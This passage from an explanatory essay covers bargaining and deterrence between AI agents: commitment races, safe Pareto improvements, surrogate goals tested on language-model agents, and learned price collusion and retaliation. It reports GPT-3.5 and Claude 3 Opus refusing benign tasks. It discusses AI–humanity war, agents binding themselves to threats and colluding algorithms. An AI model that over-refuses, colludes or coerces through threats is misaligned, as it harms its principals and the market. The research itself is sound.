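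A binding program could solve the problem by fixing the second division in advance, provided that A can't escape the commitment as it grows more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, points out that intentions can shift along with power. This difficulty may be worse for an AI agent, since its owner can retrain it between rounds.

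AI systems sometimes bargain over something that is itself a source of power. An agent that gives up computing time today, for example, may bargain from a weaker position tomorrow. Powell describes Fearon's result that the parties never fight if power changes smoothly with the amount conceded. The side gaining power demands a series of concessions, each just small enough that the other side has no reason to resist. Fighting becomes possible when a small concession can produce a jump in power.

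Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such jumps in a conflict between humans and AI. He points to abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, to AI that improves AI, and to scaling laws, by which language models' prediction errors fall in a regular way as data and computing power grow. He also argues that there is no obvious compromise over a system's right to improve itself, because even limited improvement shifts power a little. Fearon's result weakens that argument, because bargaining can survive small, smooth shifts in power.

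Researchers have extensively measured how fast AI capabilities improve, but Goldstein says there is no obvious way to convert test scores into chances of winning a conflict. An experimenter could measure that chance directly for two programs by having copies of them compete many times on a closed network. One program's share of wins would estimate *p*₁, and repeating the contest after an update to one of the programs would give *p*₂. The computing time or finished work lost in each contest would give the costs. The experimenter could then vary the size of the update and see whether the agent falling behind starts to attack near the predicted threshold. Goldstein's case rests on general trends in AI and the history of war, not on measurements of this kind.

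### The advantage of striking first

Even with no growth on either side, a large enough advantage from striking first can make every division unstable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first but 0.3 if B does, and fighting again costs each side 0.1. A can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by striking first, so it needs a share of at least 0.7 to hold back. B wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Together they need 1.3, but the prize is 1. No division is stable when the difference between A's two chances of winning, here 0.5, exceeds the combined costs of fighting, here 0.2.

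If A and B are equally likely to strike first, A can expect 0.45 from fighting and B 0.35, so both would still do better with a peaceful split of 0.55 to 0.45. But neither can trust the other to respect it. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a party that decides not to strike gives its opponent the chance to strike. Repeated dealings don't help if the first strike eliminates the victim, because nobody is left to retaliate.

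Some advantages for the attacker narrow the range of stable divisions without closing it. Fearon noted that this happens if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending. He also doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thought it more plausible that they narrow the range and so make other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome. Europe's leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. This historical argument may be weaker for software, where an update can create a new advantage overnight.

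The prospect of harm deters a party only if the party can avoid that harm by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows this for a race to deploy advanced AI. If a catastrophe would hit both sides whichever of them caused it, each side's payoff includes that harm whether the side deploys or waits. The harm therefore cancels out when each side compares its options, and it deters neither of them, however large it is.

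First-strike advantage is easy to define for programs. An experimenter could set two agents against each other on a test network, let each move first in half of the runs, and compare their win rates when moving first and second. Faster detection of attacks, or backup copies on other machines, would reduce the advantage without changing either agent's goals. If attacks became rarer once the advantage fell below the agents' combined losses from fighting, that would be good evidence for the mechanism. However, win rates from one network would be a poor guide to another, because the advantage depends on each side's particular vulnerabilities.

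### Advanced AI as a party to the bargain

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, applied the bargaining model to conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. Such systems might avoid conflict by inspecting copies of each other, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. One essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives reasons they might fight anyway. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build a transparent successor. Building one may also take so long that an agent falls dangerously behind its rivals. A complex system's willingness to fight may also have no short description, in which case others could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.

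Perfect commitment and disclosure might remove the problems of hidden information and broken promises, but partial progress could make matters worse. Slightly more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, some of which they would carry out. DiGiovanni's more recent *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) sets private information aside and lets agents choose when to commit and what to learn before they do. It also drops the assumption that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium.

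Clifton and colleagues add that some agents may not mind conflict very much. A spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as partial compensation for its own, so there are fewer divisions it prefers to fighting. Training could produce such agents if it rewards those that score best relative to their opponents. In the extreme case, two agents care only about the difference between their scores. One agent's gain is then the other's loss, so no division can leave both better off than fighting would. Researchers can set the degree of spite exactly by changing how much weight the training reward gives to the opponent's score.

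Goldstein's paper is about a war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He argues that both sides would struggle to estimate their chances of winning, because no such war has happened before, the weapons would be new, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. He recognises that uncertainty alone need not lead to disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He replies that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that humans may be overconfident. This is plausible, but it drops the assumption of full rationality, under which Fearon attributed disagreement to private information alone.

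One objection raised in discussion of the paper's online summary, *Will AI and humanity go to war*, is that bargaining may hardly matter if AI becomes far stronger than humans, just as learning to negotiate with people would do little to help ants survive. Goldstein accepts that the model does not apply to such extreme disparities. Under the formula, if the stronger side is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, some divisions are still better for both sides than war, but all of them give the weaker side almost nothing.

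In separate work, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose profitable trade if they fought. Their initial model has two players, a united humanity and a single AI, and each either attacks the other or leaves it alone. With many developers and AI systems, a contract that keeps one pair at peace might not restrain the others.

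## When threats collide, and how to make a failed threat harmless

In the game of chicken, the first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this advantage could lead AI systems to commit too early and with too little thought. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in, and it gives in to any threat it believes, unless its reputation matters more. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to anyone who finds out before deciding. Being first depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, because a commitment made yesterday has no effect on an agent that commits today without having heard of it.

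Suppose each driver gets −9 in a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Let *r* be the chance that the other driver has already committed to going straight. A driver who commits without checking gets −9 against a committed driver and 5 against a free one, an average of 5 − 14*r*. A driver who stays free gets 1 against a committed driver and 3 against a free one (if both then swerve), an average of 3 − 2*r*. Committing is better if *r* is below one sixth. If both drivers put *r* at one tenth, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from staying free, so both commit and they crash.

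Good intentions don't prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what a fair demand is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Say A and B are dividing ten hours of computing time, of which B can use at most five. The Nash solution gives each of them five hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 hours and B about 3.3, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and B to the Nash split, they demand more than ten hours between them, and each sees the other as a bully.

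Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. People have some protection because they can't bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A program might only have to edit its own code to make such a threat binding. He describes his claims as weakly held, and says only that the stakes justify much more thought, not that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome.

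### Why better commitments don't settle the bargain

One obvious repair is a conditional commitment to drive straight unless the other driver has already committed to doing so. This avoids the crash, but an opponent who reads the condition can win by committing unconditionally. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that agents therefore have an incentive to make their demands independent of each other's. If both agents do this, they are back in an ordinary game of chicken, in which each drives straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

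Conditional commitments work well in the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In chicken, the players want different outcomes, and the commitment folk theorem doesn't determine which one results.

Agents could also refuse to reward commitments made to exploit them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay proposed a rule for two agents splitting $10, where one considers $5 fair and the other will accept no less than $6. Under this rule, the first agent accepts the demand with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demand then earns the second agent slightly less than $5 on average, so it would do better to accept an even split.

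The rule removes the incentive to exploit, but it depends on a shared idea of fairness. In the computing-time example, B considers five hours fair and would accept A's demand for 6.7 slightly less than three times in four, so the two would fight in at least a quarter of such disputes even though both were trying to be fair. DiGiovanni objects more broadly that the rule ends conflict only if nearly every capable agent follows it or the others adjust to those that do, and that an agent that doesn't want to be exploited has a reason not to adjust. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he finds these arguments for that view unconvincing.

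An agent can also refuse to look at its opponent's commitments. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't be intimidated by an opponent who throws away the steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing it away. But refusing to look is itself a commitment, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, relied on the similar idea that an agent can resist the other's influence by not simulating it until both have committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

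### Making the collision cheaper

All these replies are meant to influence who gives way. A safe Pareto improvement leaves that open and changes the game so that every party is at least as well off, however the original game would have been played. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. They developed it in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) because they consider predicting which equilibrium players will reach an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem.

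A simple agreement may fail for this reason. The two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. But a driver who is sure the other will swerve expects 5 and refuses the toss. Even an unsure driver may claim to be sure, in the hope of a better offer.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how to avoid the disagreement in a game they call Chicken with Concede. It keeps the payoffs used above and adds one action for Player 2. Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 the column.

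| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives Player 2 nothing, while swerving gives it 1 or 3. Swerving is therefore better whatever Player 1 does (Concede is strictly dominated), so a rational Player 2 would never concede. Yet conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can use this surplus if they agree in advance to share it.

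They do so by playing a token game in which each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and both reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed to respond to each combination with certain actions and payments.

| What the papers say | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
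| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

Each new payoff is 0.5*v* + 2.5, where *v* is the old one. This halves all differences between payoffs and then adds the same amount to each, so the better choice in the old game is still better in the new one, and each player should expect its opponent to act as before. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, for example, each dares one time in six in both games. But every outcome is now at least as good for both players. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, and a collision gives each player −2 instead of −9.

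Softening the collision further, say to 0, while leaving the other new payoffs alone would change the incentives. In the random equilibrium, each player would then dare one time in four, and collisions would happen in one game in 16 instead of one in 36. By moving all the payoffs together, the players avoid encouraging each other to take more risks.

The argument depends on two assumptions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer state explicitly. The first is that players never use strictly dominated actions, so removing these doesn't change how they play. The second is that players play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption determines who will swerve. Both are plausible for rational players, but they are claims about behaviour, not theorems.

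### Promises that others can check afterwards

The players must also keep their promises once they have seen the papers, though Player 1 would rather keep the 8 it gets when Player 2 concedes. The earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that anyone can verify afterwards by observing the game. A court can enforce such a promise, and a player that breaks one can lose its reputation.

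These promises suit opaque systems such as neural networks because a missing payment is easy to spot. In the 2022 version, the players instead gave their representatives different goals, and outsiders would have to inspect a representative's decision-making to confirm that it had those goals.

The 2025 paper covers three kinds of verifiable commitment. Players can promise not to use certain actions, which the paper calls disarmament; they can agree to a token game; or they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and promise to act on that information. If all players can make the third kind of commitment, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the original game could end in an inefficient outcome. But this commitment requires proof of what an agent would have done, which may be as hard to obtain as proof of its goals.

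The paper's main example shows that token games can work without payments. Two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it with its navy or by announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, each loses 10. A lottery over outcomes that neither country would risk by default can give them 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. The example changes each payoff *v* to 0.6*v* + 2, which raises 2 to 3.2 and reduces the loss in a naval clash from 10 to 4. The paper's table gives a loss of 5.5 for the clash, which doesn't fit this rule. A fair coin toss between the two-navy and two-announcement outcomes gives the correct figure of 4. Cryptographic coin flipping lets both sides check that the lottery was fair.

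### When safe improvements exist

With payments, a safe improvement always exists if the players can jointly produce a higher total than any outcome they might reach by default. Chicken with Concede meets this condition. Ordinary symmetric chicken doesn't, because three of its four outcomes produce the maximum total of 6. None of those three can improve for one player without getting worse for the other, so the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 must stay fixed. A rule that only rescales and shifts payoffs can't keep those numbers fixed without keeping every other payoff fixed too, so it can't improve the crash.

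Even a small asymmetry in payoffs can help one player. If Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when only it dares, a token game can reduce Player 1's loss in a crash from 9 to 6, but Player 2 gains nothing.

An outsider can make improvement possible in symmetric chicken too. The players agree to produce the full total of 6 whatever is written on their papers, but to make payments that leave each with the payoff the papers would have given it. If "dare" is written on both papers, each player still gets −9, and the remaining 24 goes to whoever holds a security that the players sold beforehand. If each dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and the players share that price. Because the holder profits from collisions, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that it can't influence the players. They also rule out commitments before the sale, since the players could use them to raise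 the price by making a collision more likely.

To compare the methods, they generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 actions, drawing each payoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| A token game, destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% |
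| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| Different goals for their representatives | 6.4% | 0% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in most of the games where they help, only one player can gain. Both can gain in about 13 percent of all games. These percentages are useful for comparing the methods, but not for estimating how often real conflicts could be improved, because their payoffs aren't random.

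A game may also have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt, which leaves them with a milder form of the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. In their example of the two assistants scheduling a meeting, each principal's preferred time is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other, a third time is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both.

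Their programs first work out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the alternatives it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. If there is none, they keep the default. The paper proves that players have no reason to avoid lists that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. Such lists guarantee a meeting, though possibly at the third time, and don't settle who gets 3. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

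### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. It is an extra goal given to an agent so that others will threaten something its owner doesn't mind losing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a dispute between two businesses. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob has instructed his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

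Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and earn Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100, and the agent gives in 60 percent of the time. Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $700 if Alice threatens to run the advertisements, and 0.6 × 500 = $300 if she threatens to burn money. Alice's expected gain is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 in both cases.

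Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would leave Alice worse off, so she might commit first and restart the race. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to estimate how much her threat was worth. A surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off and requires no such estimate.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat that should have no effect. The models only chose whether to give in, and the researchers sampled each decision 20 times to estimate how often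 they did.

They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision. Each step ran in a separate conversation, so the model making the decision never saw the surrogate threat.
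- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Accuracy was measured as the squared difference between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats under a method and how often it had given in to ordinary threats before the method was applied. An error of 0.001 therefore means a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning was the most accurate, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the language models. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left the response to ordinary threats essentially unchanged.

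The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal might start protecting banknotes everywhere, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns them. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

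Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus but not GPT-4, apparently because Claude 3 Opus refused to answer more often.

All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current models. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The threats were also simple, each with an obvious surrogate and only two possible responses. A real target might counter hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

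### What both sides have to believe

The experiment covers only the target's side of the exchange, with no Alice to decide whether to change her threat. She has good reason to hesitate. Bob would benefit most from an agent that only pretended to care about burned money, because Alice would then waste her threat. If the two threats cost her the same and she doubts the surrogate goal even slightly, the advertisements are the safer threat.

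Bob can give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Suppose that it now gives in to them only 50 percent of the time, and to threats of burning money 60 percent of the time. Let *c* be Alice's confidence that Bob has really done this. If he hasn't, the agent gives in to ordinary threats 60 percent of the time and ignores burned money. Alice prefers to threaten to burn money if

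0.6*c* > 0.5*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* has to be above 6/7, or about 86 percent. A larger reduction lowers the confidence required. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out its drawback: if Alice simply overlooks the surrogate goal, Bob has changed how his agent responds to real threats and may regret it.

The three-step procedure may be easier to make credible than fine-tuning, because its instructions are ordinary text and code that Bob could show to Alice, whereas a fine-tuned goal is hidden in a network's parameters. He would still have to prove that the agent she is dealing with runs that code.

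The agent must also give in about as often as before. With the figures above, Alice's expected profit from a threat is 400*g* − 100 dollars, where *g* is the chance that the agent gives in. At 60 percent, she makes $140 on average. If the surrogate goal raised that chance to 80 percent, she would make $220 and have more reason to threaten. If it lowered the chance to 20 percent, she would lose $20 on average by threatening to burn money, and would go back to the advertisements.

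Threats could become more common even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. A company can be taken to court for spreading false rumours, and burning its own money probably carries less risk, so the threatener may have less to lose by making the surrogate threat. In the example, Bob loses $300 per threat instead of $700, so he would be worse off if he received more than 2.3 times as many threats.

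Finally, both sides have to expect the new game to go like the old one. DiGiovanni describes how this expectation could fail under a different procedure for softening conflicts. An agent might refuse to take part because it expects the other side to demand more once conflict has become less harmful. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise. The same objection applies to surrogate goals, because if failed threats no longer hurt Bob, he has a reason to make his agent tougher, and Alice can foresee this.

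Language models raise a further doubt, because they don't respond to payoffs alone. In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones, and they had to add detailed instructions about which threats to ignore. A model this sensitive to how a threat sounds might well play two mathematically equivalent games differently. The three-step procedure avoids this problem for the target if the rewriting is accurate, because the model that decides sees only an ordinary threat. The procedure doesn't translate the game for the threatener, which might still play the two versions differently.

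For token games, this assumption is easy to test. An experimenter could have copies of the same two agents play the original chicken and its improved version many times, and compare how often each agent dares. If each agent dares one time in six in the original but one time in two in the improved version, they would collide in a quarter of the games instead of one in 36. The loss from each collision would fall from 9 to 2, but the average loss from collisions would double, from 0.25 to 0.5 per game.

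## Do learning algorithms deter one another? Tests in pricing and trading

Surrogate goals and token games need someone to design them, but agents that learn by trial and error might develop threats on their own if they find that punishing a rival increases their profit. Researchers have looked for such threats in simulated markets, where each agent tries only to raise its own profit. These experiments are the most direct evidence on deterrence between AI systems, because no agent plays the part of a state and the threatened harm is a loss of the profit the other agent pursues.

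### When the threat of punishment is enough

A trigger strategy cooperates until the other side deviates and then punishes. The harshest version, grim trigger, defects for ever after a single defection. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), a defector gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Grim trigger deters if

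2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which gives the familiar threshold of one half, δ ≥ 1/2. A player who gives the next round less than half the weight of the present one will defect, however certain the punishment is.

Shorter punishments can also deter, but they are easier to get round. Suppose a rule answers a defection with one round of defection and then cooperates again, whatever the other player did in the meantime. Let δ be 0.95. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so it ends up 0.85 behind. But a player who defects in every round earns 5 and 1 alternately. Compared with steady cooperation, it gains

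2 − 2δ + 2δ² − … = 2/(1 + δ),

or about 1.03. The rule deters a single defection but not constant defection. (With two rounds of punishment it would deter both.) An experimenter who tried only the single defection would wrongly conclude that cheating doesn't pay.

### Two sellers that learn from a table

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on learned punishment. Two simulated sellers offer similar products, and the cheaper one attracts more customers. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet only once, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. Undercutting a seller that charges the monopoly price is profitable in the short run, so the market resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves.

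Each seller used Q-learning, a method that records experience in a table. The table has a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, with later rounds discounted, that will follow from taking that action in that situation. In this market, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each round, the seller updates the cell it has just used:

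new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment and δ was 0.95. A seller usually picks the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes it picks one at random so that it can discover a better price. The chance of a random choice gradually falls towards zero.

The sellers couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at first. Their behaviour typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. By then they were earning, on average, 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. Economists count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments make undercutting unprofitable. Collusion in this sense is deterrence by punishment, and the threatened harm is a price war.

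Calvano and colleagues used a forced-deviation test to look for the punishment. Once the sellers had settled, the researchers made one of them undercut the other for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then went back to following their own tables. The rival cut its price in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the deviator earned less overall than if it had not undercut.

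Two other findings pointed to deterrence. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further in the next round, which would be odd if prices were merely returning to their usual level. Patience also mattered roughly as the theory predicts. In this market, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices only if δ is above about 0.4, and at δ = 0.35 the sellers' extra profit fell to 16 percent of the monopoly level.

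### What the punishment fails to deter

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then froze the sellers' tables so that new learning could not affect later behavior. The original pattern held. Prices recovered after a forced cut in 98.2 percent of pairs, and the one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 percent.

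They then checked whether the rival's response behaves like a punishment, and several results suggested that it doesn't:

- Forcing a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level drew the same response as a cut. The rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In about nine pairs out of ten, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices, so the market would have recovered from any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70.4 percent of the time, though more slowly.
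- Swapping partners between pairs destroyed most of the coordination. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134.
- When the sellers met a scripted opponent that played grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds and brought permanent punishment on themselves.

Most of these results are compatible with real punishment. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a trigger strategy may punish any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. A good scheme should also lead back to cooperation from every situation, and Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 percent of their pairs did so. They had also swapped partners, with learning switched on, and the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent before partly recovering. Two sellers that enforce different prices would each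 punish the other's price as a departure, so this drop doesn't rule out deterrence between the original partners. Coordination collapsed just as far when the swapped sellers came from pairs with the same price, but those pairs may have learned different ways of returning to it.

The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from calculating a seller's best possible deviation. Because the rival's table is frozen, this is a fixed problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. The best deviation accounts for the rival's reaction and may continue for as long as it is profitable. It raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one seller could gain by deviating. Like the one-round punishment above, the learned response therefore deters a single price cut followed by a return to normal, but not a deviation planned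 around the punishment.

This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reported that sellers typically lost only about 0.2 percent of their profit by not playing a best response, and that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit them. Part of the gap comes from training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five new pairs until they met the original standard of stability, the average gain from the best deviation was 10.4 percent. They attribute the rest of the gap to the 2020 calculation, which they read as changing one move at a time and assuming that the seller then returns to its old table. That reading is plausible, but the 2020 paper describes the result as a comparison with the best response. Running both calculations on the same tables would settle the question.

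Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the sellers never discover that cheating is profitable. As random choices become rarer, the sellers visit only a small part of their tables, and the values elsewhere remain close to guesses. A profitable deviation may require several unusual moves in a row, which a seller that experiments one move at a time will almost never make. On this account, the sellers keep prices high mostly out of ignorance rather than deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't deny that the rival's response may still discourage single price cuts, which are the deviations a learner is most likely to try.

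### Retaliation in trading and electricity markets

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found more consistent punishment among trading agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both, so together they did best by selling at an even pace, but each could gain by selling ahead of the other. The agents were neural networks that saw past prices and their own past trades, but not each other's trades. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold at an even pace.

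To find a tempting deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against a seller that followed the average learned schedule and never reacted. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of this deviation. The rival could detect it only through the price. In steps two to five, the rival sold more than usual, which pushed the price down while the deviator still had units to sell. In every run, whichever agent deviated, this cost the deviator more than it had gained.

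The retaliation cost the rival almost nothing, which removes one of the usual reasons to doubt a threat. It also went beyond self-interest, since the researchers found, among thousands of similar schedules, some that would have earned the rival more while hurting the deviator less.

However, the experiment forced only the first trade, and from the second step on the deviator went back to its learned behaviour, just as the undercutting seller did in 2020. The deviation also came from training against an opponent that never reacts, so it wasn't designed to withstand retaliation. An agent trained against the real rival might find a schedule that the extra selling can't punish. Until somebody tests the best deviation, the objection from the pricing audit applies here too. The punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 paired comparisons, but these came from only 20 experiments, each repeated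 500 times with little variation because the researchers had removed almost all random price movement.

During training, deviations of this kind became more common until around episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as did the extra selling that followed them. Koulouris and Campajola interpret this as deterrence taking effect. But the training schedule steadily reduced random experimentation until episode 30,000, which could have caused at least part of the decline.

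A longer forced deviation is a harder test. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power generators that learn how much to charge. They trained agents in 18 versions of the market and chose three with high prices for closer study. In each, they made one generator switch to whichever bid was most profitable against its rivals' latest bids, updated every round. In two markets, the rivals temporarily lowered their bids, which cut the deviator's profit. In the third, they barely reacted, and the researchers attribute the high prices there to grid bottlenecks that shield some generators from competition.

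They then trained new agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. These agents had neither the information nor the incentive to punish, and the punishment disappeared, but the generators' bids did not fall systematically. Something other than retaliation, probably the bottlenecks, must have supported much of the high price even in the markets where retaliation occurred. They could not have learned this from a forced deviation alone, which can show that a threat exists but not that it keeps prices high.

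### Language models that set prices

Q-learning is too slow for many real markets, but language models are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one from 2020 for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers later obtained similar results with GPT-5.2.

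Fish and colleagues also found signs that the agents were avoiding price wars. When they rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, the agent charged more, by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut lowered prices by about the same amount. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but this doesn't show that undercutting would have started one. Their evidence of retaliation is a correlation: under the instructions that produced higher prices, a rival's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next round.

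A seller may follow a price cut without intending to punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculated that a seller in this market that cares only about current profit would respond to a cut by lowering its own price by 29 to 44 percent as much. They also found a positive correlation of 0.21 in a language model that had no reason to punish, because they had told it to consider only the current round.

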